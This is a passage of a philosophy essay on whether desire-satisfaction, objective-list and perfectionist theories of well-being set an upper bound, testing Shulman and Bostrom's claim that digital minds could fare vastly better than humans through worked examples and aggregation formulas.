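# Upper bounds on well-being in desire-satisfaction, objective-list and perfectionist theories

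## Theories of well-being and the claim that digital minds could fare far better than humans

Philosophers use "well-being", or "welfare", to mean how well a life goes for the one who lives it. They disagree about what well-being consists in, but several of their theories seem to imply an upper bound, a level that no life, or no moment of a life, can exceed. For example, a person can at most have all their desires satisfied, and cannot become better than perfect.

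Whether well-being has an upper bound matters for how humans compare with digital minds, which run on computer hardware. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, partly because a single digital mind might live much better than any human does. That part of the argument fails, however well digital minds are designed, if there is an upper bound and people whose lives go very well are already near it.

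### What "good for" means

Well-being concerns what is "good for" someone, which can differ from what is good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. A gift to charity may likewise be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but that leaves open whether giving it was good for the donor. So someone who credits a digital mind with enormous well-being is claiming that its life goes enormously well for it, not that it is clever, useful or admirable.

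A theory of well-being covers only what is good for someone in itself, so it leaves out things like wages, which are good for what they buy. Well-being can be negative, as it is for a person in terrible, unending agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all. A person's well-being at a particular time can also differ from their well-being over a whole life, since a life that is good overall may include some wretched years. Some philosophers think the order matters too, so that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and gets worse, even if both contain the same total well-being.

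### One life, judged by each theory

Suppose a country vet has been married for thirty years, has two close friends, and writes a history of her valley in the evenings. She badly wants the history to be true. She finishes it, and it gives her great pleasure. But her main chapter relies on a forged charter, and she dies without finding out.

According to hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, and in Jeremy Bentham's simple version the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. For a hedonist, the forgery doesn't make the vet's life any worse, because it never changed how the vet felt.

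Desire theorists disagree. They hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires (economists call them "preferences") come true, which depends on how the world is. The vet felt satisfied, but her desire for a true history was frustrated, so her life went somewhat less well than she supposed. One motive for this view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a machine that gives a person any experiences they like for the rest of their life. Someone on the machine who wants to write a great novel has the experience of writing one without actually writing it, so their desire is not satisfied.

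Hardly anyone holds the theory without restrictions. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, describes the usual ones. One would count only intrinsic desires, those for things wanted for their own sake, so the vet's desire for a reader's ticket at the county archive would add nothing of its own. Others would count only desires about states of affairs that essentially involve the person, or only those the person would have under ideal conditions of knowledge. Mogensen also discusses a distinction from the philosophers Sumner and Heathwood between being moved to do something and finding it attractive. When the vet gets up at three in the morning for a difficult calving, she is moved to go, so in one sense she wants to. But if the prospect doesn't appeal to her at all, it is hard to believe that getting up benefits her merely because she was moved to do it. These restrictions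 matter for digital minds because they determine which of an engineered mind's desires can contribute to its well-being.

Even a fully informed desire can look like a poor guide to a good life. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants most of all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her. Others conclude that the desire-satisfaction theory gets the relation between desire and value backwards. The vet wants her history to be true because she thinks truth is worth having, and it seems odd to say that truth is good for her only because she wants it.

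That thought leads to objective-list theories, which hold that several different things are good for a person, and not because the person wants them. Common entries are knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and aesthetic appreciation, and some lists include pleasure and satisfied desire. As Shulman and Bostrom describe these theories, at least some of the goods require success by a standard outside the subject's own attitudes. The vet's marriage and friendships are good for her on this view, and so is the finished book, though less than it would have been without the forgery. Her belief about how the valley was settled does not count as knowledge, because it is false. Critics object that these theories imply that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which an item benefits a person only if they enjoy or want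 it, a condition the vet meets.

Perfectionists may agree with list theorists about every item on the list, but they also offer a theory of why the items are good. In Thomas Hurka's version, which was influenced by Aristotle, things are good for us because they perfect human nature. If acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, knowledge belongs on the list for that reason. Aristotle himself took the characteristic activity of human beings to be the exercise of reason, and argued that the human good lies in exercising it well. By that measure the vet did well in the surgery and in the archive, and the forgery may reduce her well-being only a little, since she could reason carefully from a document she had every reason to trust. Philosophers often call this sort of well-being "flourishing". It depends on what kind of being someone is, and a digital mind may be a very different kind of being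 from a human.

### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

The idea of a being that fares incomparably better than people do entered recent philosophy as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the one moral requirement is to maximise total well-being. In 1974 Nozick described "utility monsters", which gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Utilitarianism would then seem to require that all of us end up "in the monster's maw", which Nozick thought plainly unacceptable. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, describes the monster as more efficient than ordinary people at turning resources into well-being, "with no upper limit". The objection depends largely on this lack of a limit, because a monster that had reached a maximum would need further resources only to stay there.

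Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can properly imagine such a creature. He wrote in 1984 that it is difficult to conceive of a life millions of times as much worth living as the lives of the best-off people. He added that a similar result follows from population size alone, since a population can in principle be as large as one likes.

Shulman and Bostrom treated the utility monster as something engineers might one day build. They found the name insulting to such beings and replaced it with "super-beneficiary", which they defined as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". (A "super-patient", by contrast, is a being whose interests count for more because its moral status is higher.) Efficiency here means well-being per unit of resources, so a super-beneficiary need not live better than a human. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that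 sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of life instead of one, and this ratio would hold even if each of those months were no better than the human's.

Shulman and Bostrom name nine routes to superhuman welfare: rapid reproduction, a low cost of living, subjective speed (more experienced time in each calendar year), a better balance of pleasure over pain, pleasures beyond the human range, preferences that take few resources to satisfy, preferences stronger than any human's, more flourishing and more of the goods on objective lists, and minds of a more efficient size.

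Five of the nine routes depend on which theory of well-being is true. The two routes through pleasure matter to hedonists and to list theorists who count pleasure as a good. The two through preferences matter to desire theorists, and the one through list goods and flourishing matters to list theorists and perfectionists. The other four (reproduction, cost of living, speed and size) are open on almost any theory, although theorists may well disagree about how fast well-being grows as a mind gets bigger. Because there are so many routes, Shulman and Bostrom consider it a fairly robust conclusion that super-beneficiaries will be feasible once technology is mature.

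They are less sure of some routes than others, mostly those that would raise a single life above the human range. They call pleasures off the human scale a more speculative possibility. They find superhumanly strong preferences "more problematic" than preferences that take few resources to satisfy, since it is unclear how to compare the strength of desires across minds. They are confident that digital minds could have more knowledge, virtue and achievement than people, but they expect such minds to flourish only "somewhat beyond" humans, and say it is less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be. The routes through reproduction and a low cost of living are much less doubtful, and neither requires any individual to fare better than a happy human.

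This applies only to machines that can have well-being, and whether any can is disputed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that leading theories of mind and of well-being together imply that some existing AI systems have well-being, even if they are not conscious. Several of the experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), however, were confident that welfare requires subjective experience. According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), no clear evidence yet settles whether language models are welfare subjects. The discussion below assumes that digital minds can have well-being and considers how much they could have.

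Comparing the lives of digital minds with ours is simplest if one theory of well-being covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view "invariabilism" and describes it as the most common one, though some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, think different theories apply to humans and non-humans. Even under a single theory, very different lives could be good for humans and digital minds. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that what is good for an AI may be very different from what is good for a human. This is compatible with a desire theory, since the two may want different things.

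### Why the question turns on theories other than hedonism

If the value of pleasure depends on its duration and intensity, then a longer or more intense pleasure is better, and nothing in the idea of intensity implies a maximum. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to think that human pleasures fall well short of what is possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or sexual act affects those chances as much per second, so selection for extreme pains was stronger than selection for extreme pleasures. An engineered mind might have pleasures as intense as our worst suffering. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether pleasure reaches a maximum when it takes up all of a mind's attention, but reply that a larger and "more conscious" mind could contain more of such pleasure. To reject this reply, a hedonist would need a further argument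 about what pleasure is or how minds contain it.

The situation looks different for desire-satisfaction theories. Suppose the vet's charter was genuine after all, and everything else she wanted came true as well. If getting everything one wants is the best that can happen to anyone, it is not obvious what a digital mind could have that would put it above her. A digital mind might not even need to be impressive to match her. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples of an easily satisfied preference is that a particular red button be pressed at least once. A mind with only that desire gets all it wants the first time somebody presses the button. If full satisfaction is the top of the scale, and if desires of this sort count, that mind is then level with the vet and with any superintelligence.

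Perfectionism also seems to imply an upper limit. A being that had completely realised its nature would seem unable to improve further, which may be part of the reason why radically superhuman flourishing is so hard to describe. Objective-list goods vary in this respect. On Shulman and Bostrom's account, a digital mind could pursue ever more elaborate projects, and they give no point at which such achievement would stop. They also imagine a digital mind that always does what is right and so remains "impeccably sinless". No human manages that, but such a mind could not become any more sinless.

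So each of the three non-hedonic theories seems to put a ceiling on well-being, though it may not. A being is fully satisfied when everything it wants has come true, but this leaves open whether a being that wants more, or wants things more strongly, has more well-being when its desires are satisfied. Perfection leaves a similar question open, since one kind of being may have much more to perfect than another.

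## What an upper bound on well-being is and what it would have to show

An upper bound on well-being is a level that no life can exceed. Every higher level is also an upper bound, so the interesting one is the lowest. The lowest bound is a maximum if some possible life reaches it, and only a limit if lives can get as close to it as you like but never reach it.

Someone who doubts that digital minds could fare vastly better than we do needs an upper bound that follows from what well-being is. If only finitely many lives are ever lived, well-being is trivially bounded, because one life will be the best or several will tie. But the best life might still be millions of times better than any human's, so this bound doesn't help the sceptic.

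### Maxima, limits and diminishing returns

Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, give a simple function for a value that someone can have in full, such as autonomy. The value rises in step with a person's resources up to a certain amount and stays the same beyond it. If well-being depended in this way on the amount of a single good, with the cut-off at 10 units, a person with 10 units and a person with a million would be equally well off.

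Suppose instead that x units of the good give a well-being of x/(1+x). Ten units give about 0.91, a thousand give about 0.999, and no amount gives 1. More is always better on this function, but someone who has a thousand units has less than 0.001 left to gain.

A logarithm also flattens out, but it has no upper bound. If well-being is the base-10 logarithm of the number of units, ten units give a well-being of 1, a thousand give 3 and a million give 6. Each unit adds less than the one before, but enough units will reach any level of well-being. A well-being of 100, for example, would take 10<sup>100</sup> units.

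Diminishing returns don't imply a bound, because the gains may not shrink fast enough. The terms shrink in both 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, but the first sum never exceeds 1, while the second eventually exceeds any number. To show that friendship can add only a limited amount to a life, a philosopher has to show that the gains from further friends shrink fast enough, not just that a tenth friend adds less than a second.

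A sceptic might need only diminishing returns, rather than an upper bound. If well-being is the base-10 logarithm of the amount of the good someone has, a flourishing human with a thousand units is at 3 and a digital mind with a billion is at 9, so a million times as much of the good makes the digital mind only three times as well off. But this reply depends on how much of the good engineers could supply, whereas a bound would hold whatever they built.

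### Raz on demands that can be fully met

In political philosophy, Raz (1986) gave an early statement of the idea that some things can be had in full when he distinguished satiable from insatiable principles, in a chapter on equality in *The morality of freedom*. A principle is satiable if its demands can be met completely, so that nothing else that happened, or might have happened, would have met them better. An insatiable principle can always be met to a higher degree. According to Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, Raz thought that the principle of making people happy is satiable and the principle of maximising pleasure is not, and he criticised utilitarians for interpreting the first principle as the second. The idea seems to be that once people are happy, the first principle is fully met, even if they could have had more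 pleasure.

Raz went further and claimed that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable. Edward objects that this doesn't fit with what Raz later wrote about a lifeguard who can reach either three drowning people or two others, but not all five. Raz held that the lifeguard has reason to save all five and should save the three because that comes closer to full compliance. Edward argues that if we can have reason to do the impossible, Raz has to be open to insatiable principles at the foundation of morality. This argument seems to confuse two senses of "can". The lifeguard can't save all five, but the demand would be fully met if all five were saved. Well-being could similarly have a maximum that no human ever reaches.

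Raz's claim about satiability concerns principles, so it is not an argument for a bound on well-being. Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, distinguishes whether a principle is satiable from whether the value it promotes is. The principle that everyone should have enough of something can be fully met even if people could always have more of it. Huseby also doubts that autonomy as a whole is satiable. Perhaps a person can be perfectly free from coercion, but they can always have more options or deliberate better. He grants that at some point further options would make no practical difference. That point might come much later for a digital mind than for a human, since a digital mind could have the time and ability to use options that a human could not.

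Even where a value is clearly satiable, well-being may not be. Huseby imagines a perfectly nourished person for whom extra vitamin D would (unrealistically) produce a nice tan. The vitamin can't nourish them further, but the tan may still make them better off. Ben Davies makes a similar concession in defending sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. Cato and Chung report that he thinks people whose justice-relevant values are sated can still become better off, though not in a way that matters to justice. So there can be a limit on what a person is owed as a matter of justice even if there is no limit on how well their life can go.

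### Why a bound needs a justified scale

Lasse Nielsen, another defender of sufficientarianism whom Cato and Chung discuss, warns against arguing about values with made-up numbers. He says ordinary numbers suggest that one more unit can always be added, which is false of a value that can be sated. This warning applies to anyone who supposes that a life could be a million times better than ours merely because it is easy to write down a million. But Cato and Chung's autonomy function shows that numbers can represent a value with a maximum. The harder problem is that different numbers can represent the same lives, and some make well-being look bounded while others don't.

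How much this matters depends on the kind of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. An interval scale also lets us compare differences. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, has a zero that isn't arbitrary, so one thing can be twice as long as another. For well-being, the natural zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it.

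We only need to rank lives by well-being to say that a digital mind would fare better than a human. To say that it would fare *vastly* better, we also have to compare the size of the gap between them with another gap, such as the one between a flourishing human life and a mediocre one, which requires at least an interval scale. Saying that its life would be "a hundred times as good" requires a ratio scale.

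Suppose three lives have well-being 1, 2 and 1,000, and we replace each number u with u/(1+u), which gives about 0.5, 0.67 and 0.999. The order is the same and zero is still zero, but the best life goes from 500 times as good as the second best to about 1.5 times as good. The new scale also has an upper bound of 1, which the old one lacked. If only the order of lives is real, neither scale is more correct, and it makes no sense to ask whether well-being itself has a numerical upper bound. An order can still have a top, because a life that is at least as good as every other keeps that position under any numbering that preserves the order. But the order alone doesn't determine whether human lives are just below the top or far below it.

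We could tell which of the two scales is closer to the truth if we knew which gambles were worth taking. Suppose someone could swap the life at 2 for a gamble between the life at 1,000 and the life at 1. On the old scale, the gamble has the higher expected well-being if the chance of the best life is above roughly one in a thousand. On the new scale, the chance has to be above one in three.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, which is standard in economics, derives a person's utility function from their preferences among gambles. Shulman and Bostrom point out that choices fix this function only up to an affine transformation, so adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one changes no choices. The result is an interval scale, and no such rescaling can make an unbounded scale bounded. However, a person may refuse a gamble because they dislike risk, not because the prize would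 do them little good. The construction also gives each agent a separate scale, and nothing in it connects a human's scale to a digital mind's. One could stipulate a connection, for example with the zero-one rule, which sets the bottom of each agent's preference ranking at 0 and the top at 1, but then everyone has the same maximum only because the rule assigned it.

Formal work on welfare often assumes a common scale. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) distinguishes comparisons of level (whether one individual is at least as well off as another) from comparisons of unit (how large one individual's gain is relative to another's). It then assumes that everyone's welfare is on the same ratio scale. That is a reasonable starting point for studying how to aggregate welfare, but much of the disagreement between the sceptic and their opponents is about whether humans and digital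 minds share such a scale.

Measurements of human well-being don't supply the missing scale either. The most common survey question, according to the Happier Lives Institute, asks people how satisfied they are with their lives from 0 to 10. Someone who answers 10 and then becomes more satisfied can only answer 10 again, so the ceiling comes from the questionnaire. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examines how findings from such surveys change if people don't use the answer scale linearly. Plausible rescalings seldom reversed the direction of an effect, but they could change its size considerably, including the size of the effect of unemployment relative to that of income. Claims about how many times better a digital mind's life could be are also claims about size, and they presumably have much weaker support, since the surveys at least compare humans who answered the same question.

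A ceiling can also come from a modeller's choice of function. *Well-being policy evaluation methodology based on WE pluralism* (2023) uses a function in which well-being approaches 1 as its inputs grow without end and −2 as they fall without end. The lower limit is further from zero because the model is meant to represent an asymmetry between well-being and ill-being. The function may be useful for comparing policies, but it assumes an upper limit and doesn't show that a life can be only so good. Justifying a bound requires a theory of well-being that explains what makes one gain in well-being larger than another.

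### How much room a bound would leave

Even a bound on a justified ratio scale settles little unless we also know how close human lives are to it. If a flourishing human's well-being is at 80% of the bound, the best possible life is 1.25 times as good as theirs. At 1%, the best possible life is 100 times as good, and at a millionth, it is a million times as good, which is roughly what Parfit found so difficult to conceive of. (If the bound is a limit and not a maximum, lives can only approach these ratios.) So someone who believes in astronomically good digital lives could accept that well-being is bounded, as long as the bound is high enough.

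It also matters which humans we compare with. Suppose flourishing people are at 80% of the bound and someone whose life is barely worth living is at 2%. A digital mind at the bound would be only slightly better off than the flourishing people, but it would be 50 times as well off as the other person.

### The sceptical argument

The case against vastly better digital lives therefore needs more than a bound. Set out in full, it has four premises:

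1. Well-being has an upper bound.
2. The bound is the same for all minds.
3. Flourishing humans are near it.
4. A bound on how well things can go at a moment also limits what matters over whole lives and populations.

If all four premises are true, digital minds can't fare vastly better than flourishing humans, and creating many of them or letting them live for a very long time can't produce vastly more of what matters. Each premise could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own defence.

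Desire theorists and perfectionists have natural candidates for a bound, but objective-list theorists have more to show. Even if friendship and virtue have maxima, one good that grows without limit could make well-being grow without limit too, unless the rule for combining the goods prevents this.

Even if each mind has a maximum level of well-being, that maximum may not be the same for all minds. If it can rise without limit from one possible mind to another, there is no upper bound on well-being in general. Shulman and Bostrom made this kind of reply about pleasure and larger minds. Nielsen's version of satiability also leaves this possibility open, because, as Cato and Chung quote him, he puts the limit at the point where it is impossible for "any human person" to be better off in the ways relevant to justice. Non-human minds might still be able to be better off than that.

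The claim that humans are near the bound can look like a suspicious coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar suspicion about the size of minds. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, huge numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. Human-sized minds would be best only if there were a threshold or kink near our own size, which they think somewhat unlikely, though more natural on accounts that tie well-being to human experience or human nature. They are discussing how efficiently minds produce well-being, but one can also ask why the best possible life should be only slightly better than ours. A defender of the claim could answer that the bound may be easy to reach, so that many kinds of creature, not just humans, would be near it. But if a mind that wants only to have a red button pressed is also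 at the bound, it is harder to believe that no life could be better than that.

A limit on how good any moment can be doesn't by itself limit the total well-being of a life or a population. Suppose that well-being at any moment can't exceed 1, that a flourishing human averages 0.8 for 80 years, and that lifetime well-being is the sum over the years. The human's total is 64. A digital mind that averages 0.8 over 8,000 years of subjective time (time as the mind itself experiences it) has a total of 6,400, a hundred times as much, though its average moment is no better than the human's. To avoid this result, the sceptic has to deny that lifetime well-being adds up in this way or find a separate bound on whole lives. Even a bound on whole lives wouldn't limit a population's total, because there could always be more lives.

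A more modest sceptic could drop the premise about lives and populations and conclude only that no digital mind could, at any moment, be vastly better off than a flourishing human. This would still rule out the most extreme descriptions of digital bliss, but not the advantages that digital minds might get from running fast, needing few resources and making copies of themselves.

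## How satisfied desires add up to a level of well-being

A desire-satisfaction theory puts an upper bound on well-being if it measures well-being by the share of a person's desires that are satisfied, since that share can't exceed 100%. There may be no upper bound if the theory instead measures the total amount of satisfied desire in a life.

### Why the theory needs a rule for adding up desires

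Much of the debate about desire theories relies on a claim that Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, calls "Better Satisfied than Frustrated": other things being equal, someone who has a desire is better off if it is satisfied than if it is frustrated. The vet wants her history to be true, so she is better off if the charter is genuine than if it is forged. But the claim only compares two outcomes for a desire that a person already has. It doesn't cover gaining, losing or never having a desire, so we can't use it to decide whether it was good for the vet to want to write a history in the first place, or whether she is better off than a neighbour who wanted much less and got all of it.

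This gap matters in ordinary life because getting what we want often makes us want something else. Someone who has always wanted a boat may buy one and then badly want a mooring she can't afford. Better Satisfied than Frustrated doesn't determine whether she is better off overall. As Hemmerich points out, it can't determine anyone's level of well-being, even in theory. A desire theorist also needs a rule of aggregation, which turns facts about all of a person's desires into a single level.

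For one person at one time, W is her level of well-being, D(x) is the strength of her desire for an outcome x, and S(x) is the degree to which that desire is satisfied, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Σ is the sum over every outcome that she has a desire about. Comparing the strengths of desires between different minds is a separate and hard problem, so the examples below assume a common scale.

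Totalism takes well-being to be the sum of satisfied desires, each weighted by its strength:

W = Σ D(x)S(x)

Proportionalism divides this sum by the combined strength of all her desires, satisfied or not, which gives the share that is satisfied:

W = (Σ D(x)S(x)) / (Σ |D(x)|)

(The vertical bars mean that we ignore minus signs, which matters only for aversions.)

Differentialism subtracts frustrated desire from satisfied desire:

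W = Σ D(x)S(x) − Σ D(x)(1 − S(x))

For example, suppose someone's only desire has strength 4 and is three-quarters satisfied. Her well-being is 3 on totalism, 0.75 on proportionalism and 3 − 1 = 2 on differentialism.

Hemmerich adapts the first two rules from Willem van der Deijl and Huub Brouwer, who call them the Absolute Model and the Relative Model. Three of their characters show how much the choice of rule matters. Bill is very rich, keeps wanting things money can buy, such as sports cars and massages, and gets them all. Eve lives quietly, sees her friends, cooks much the same food every day and wants little else. Will is like Bill but forms new desires even faster, and some go unsatisfied. Every desire in the example has strength 1.

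| | Desires | Satisfied | Totalism | Proportionalism | Differentialism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Eve | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Will | 60 | 51 | 51 | 0.85 | 42 |

Under totalism, Will is slightly better off than Bill, and Bill is five times as well off as Eve. Under differentialism, Bill is better off than Will, but Eve is still far worse off than both. Only proportionalism implies that Eve is as well off as Bill, with Will slightly worse off than them.

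### Which of the rules has an upper bound

On totalism and differentialism, one more satisfied desire of strength 1 always adds 1 to a person's well-being. There may be a limit to how many desires a human can have at once, and so to how well a human can fare. But well-being in general is bounded only if the same limit on the number and strength of desires applies to every possible mind. A digital mind with five million satisfied desires of strength 1 would be 100,000 times as well off as Bill.

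On proportionalism, that mind would have a well-being of 1, the same as Bill and Eve. This is the maximum for all minds, since nobody can satisfy more than all of their desires, and contented humans can reach it. Will is close to it, since a life at 1 is only about 1.2 times as good as his. Many people presumably have a larger share of frustrated desires than Will, but even for someone who gets just 30% of what they want, the best possible life is only about three times as good as their own. So proportionalism, if true, gives sceptics about vastly better digital lives most of the support they need, at least for well-being at a moment.

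Hemmerich's formulas can represent an aversion as a desire with negative strength, so an aversion to pain counts against someone when they are in pain. When they aren't, it adds nothing to the top of the proportionalist's fraction but still adds its strength to the bottom. Someone with 50 satisfied desires and 50 equally strong aversions to things that never happen would therefore score only 0.5. A digital mind without aversions could then be twice as well off as a human who avoids everything they hate, which seems wrong.

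The proportionalist can fix this by treating an aversion to pain as a desire not to be in pain, which is satisfied whenever the person isn't in pain. But then no score can be below 0, so someone in terrible agony would have a merely neutral life. To allow negative scores again, the proportionalist could subtract the share of desires that are frustrated from the share that are satisfied. Will would then score 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, someone with only frustrated desires would score −1, and the maximum would still be 1.

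### Depression and the advantages of wanting little

The main objection to proportionalism comes from cases of depression, which can make people lose interest in almost everything. Suppose Mark used to love tennis, but is now depressed and wants only to sit on the couch and watch YouTube videos, which he does all day. Hemmerich describes a similar case in which Anna's one remaining desire is to lie in bed all day. Both desires are satisfied, so proportionalism gives Mark and Anna each a score of 1 and implies that nobody could be better off than they are.

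Ian Tully discusses an even more extreme case, using Viktor Frankl's description of prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who became so apathetic that they no longer responded to threats or punishment. If these prisoners had no desires, proportionalism has to divide zero by zero and gives them no level of well-being. Totalism and differentialism give them a level of 0. This is more plausible than a perfect score, but it still seems too high, because 0 is a neutral level and these men's lives were terrible.

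A proportionalist could reply that most depressed people aren't like Anna. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) argues in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* that severe depression often weakens people's motivation while leaving their desires intact. One of his examples is a man who was too depressed to get out of bed for his son's wedding and said that missing it broke his heart. His strong desire to attend was frustrated, so his share of satisfied desires would be lower than Anna's. Depressed people may also hate how they feel. If Mark's desire to stay on the couch has strength 1 and his aversion to his low mood has strength 9, the original formula with aversions gives him (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.

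This reply doesn't help with people who no longer mind their condition. Andrew Spaid imagines a depressed woman, Jane, who understands that treatment would restore a normal range of desires but refuses it because she thinks nothing is worth doing. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that Jane may want to be badly off, and that this desire motivates her out of proportion to its strength while her stronger desires go frustrated. That may be true of some patients, but he allows that other cases may remain, and even one possible case is a problem for proportionalism because the rule is supposed to apply to every mind. Engineers could create such a case on purpose, such as Shulman and Bostrom's mind that wants only to have a red button pressed and has no hidden desires to be frustrated.

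Perhaps that mind is as well off as *it* can be once somebody presses the button. But the sceptic needs the stronger claim that it is as well off as *anyone* can be, and Anna's case makes this hard to believe. Under proportionalism, wanting more does not in itself raise a person's well-being. This is why there is a maximum and why Anna reaches it.

Proportionalism is attractive mainly because it fits what van der Deijl and Brouwer call the Epicurean Intuition, the idea that losing an unsatisfied desire can directly make a person better off. They name it after Epicurus, who recommended giving up the desire for luxurious food. Suppose Will stops wanting the nine things he can't get. His score rises from 0.85 to 1 on proportionalism and from 42 to 51 on differentialism, but stays at 51 on totalism. The intuition therefore counts against totalism. But it doesn't support an upper bound, because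 differentialism fits it equally well and is unbounded.

Breaking ties in favour of the person with fewer unsatisfied desires would help the totalist little, because the rule applies only when the totals are equal. Someone with 11 satisfied desires and 20 unsatisfied ones would still count as better off than Eve.

The further judgement that Eve is as well off as Bill does support a bound. It certainly seems wrong to say that her life is only a fifth as good as his. But this may be because we don't believe that all the desires in the example are equally strong. We may suspect that Eve cares about her friends far more than Bill cares about his next massage. If each of her ten desires has strength 5, she is exactly as well off as Bill under all three rules.

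### Could a mixed rule keep the bound?

A simple average of the totalist and proportionalist scores, which might appeal to someone who likes parts of both views, has no upper bound. If the total has any weight, a mind with enough satisfied desires can exceed any level of well-being.

A more complicated rule could keep an upper bound. Suppose well-being is the satisfied share multiplied by T/(1+T), where T is the totalist's score. Bill then scores about 0.98, Eve 0.91, Will 0.83 and Anna (if her one desire has strength 1) 0.5. This ranking is more plausible than those the simpler rules give. Will would also gain by losing his unsatisfied desires, as the Epicurean Intuition requires, and nobody could score more than 1. So the depression objection doesn't rule out every bounded desire theory.

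Anna's 0.5 still looks too high, though, and nothing about desires gives us a reason to use T/(1+T) rather than another function. With T/(1,000+T), for example, Bill scores only about 0.05, and a digital mind with enough satisfied desires could be about 20 times as well off as he is. Both functions have a maximum that no mind can exceed, but Bill is near it only with the first. A defender of the mixed rule would have to explain why extra satisfied desires add less and less, and why the benefit shrinks at a rate that leaves humans near the maximum.

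### Totalism and trivially satisfied desires

Jacob Barrett recommends that desire theorists accept totalism. In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* (2021), a reply to van der Deijl and Brouwer, he argues that totalism avoids their objections and suggests that it may also deal with adaptive desires, which people form by adjusting to bad circumstances. A total might help with these because a prisoner who learns to want only what the prison provides may have all her desires satisfied but much less satisfied desire in total than she had outside. Similarly, Mark's total goes down when he stops caring about tennis.

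Critics object that this explanation of Mark's misfortune abandons what made desire theories appealing. Peter Railton, whom Heathwood (2019) quotes in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, held that what is good for a person must connect with what they would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. Mark no longer cares about tennis, so the critics doubt that losing the desire to play can be bad for him. The totalist can answer that tennis would be good for Mark only if he wanted it. Losing the desire isn't bad for him in itself, but it leaves less in his life that is good for him.

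This answer seems consistent with Railton's idea, but it implies that we can improve a life by adding and satisfying new desires, even ones the person never wanted to have. Differentialists have to agree, and the implication is much harder to accept when the desires are satisfied from the start.

Hemmerich calls a desire "trivially satisfied" if it is already satisfied when someone forms it. When he was at school, a friend told him about Euler's identity, e<sup>iπ</sup> + 1 = 0, and he found it so beautiful that he wanted it to be true, which it already was. He later enjoyed learning about the proofs, and that pleasure may have been good for him. But totalism implies that his well-being went up as soon as he formed the desire, before he had that pleasure. In another of his examples, Gertrude turns 80 and forms the desire to live past 70, then the desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. She feels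 no gratitude or gladness about any of this, so it is hard to believe that each new desire makes her better off.

Trivially satisfied desires can also raise a score on proportionalism, but only up to the maximum. If Will forms 40 of them, each with strength 1, his share rises from 51/60 to 91/100, and however many he forms, it can't rise by more than 0.15 in total. On totalism, the same 40 desires raise his score from 51 to 91, and he could keep raising it without limit, since there are infinitely many sums he could want to come out right. A digital mind that wanted a million truths of arithmetic to be true, each with strength 1, would be 20,000 times as well off as Bill, even if nobody did anything for it.

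Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. There are vastly more than fourteen, so the desire is satisfied from the start. If this is the mind's only desire, totalism implies that its well-being equals the strength of that desire, so making the desire a million times stronger would make the mind a million times better off. Preferences this easy to satisfy may be a way to create super-beneficiaries, but they also make totalism look doubtful, since it is unclear why a mind's life should be wonderful merely because it strongly wants something that was true anyway.

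Some desire theorists accept what their theory implies about strange desires, for example that counting blades of grass is good for Rawls's mathematician because he wants to do it. Hemmerich argues that this response is less convincing for trivially satisfied desires, because the implausible claim is then about us. A totalist has to say that you would be better off right now if you came to want 396 + 575 to equal 971, even if you have no interest in mathematics.

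### Whether restricting the desires that count restores a bound

The obvious solution, excluding trivially satisfied desires, is difficult to carry out without excluding others that seem to matter. If we exclude desires that are already satisfied when they are formed, Dorothy's strong desire to live past 50 would count if she formed it one second before her fiftieth birthday but not if she formed it a second later, though it is hard to see why the second should matter. We could also exclude desires that are almost certain to come true, but then eating their favourite lunch wouldn't be good for someone who was almost certain to get it.

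Hemmerich argues that the more familiar restrictions don't work either. An adult who forms the desire to live past the age of five satisfies it trivially, but the desire is about oneself and one's life as a whole, and full information wouldn't remove it.

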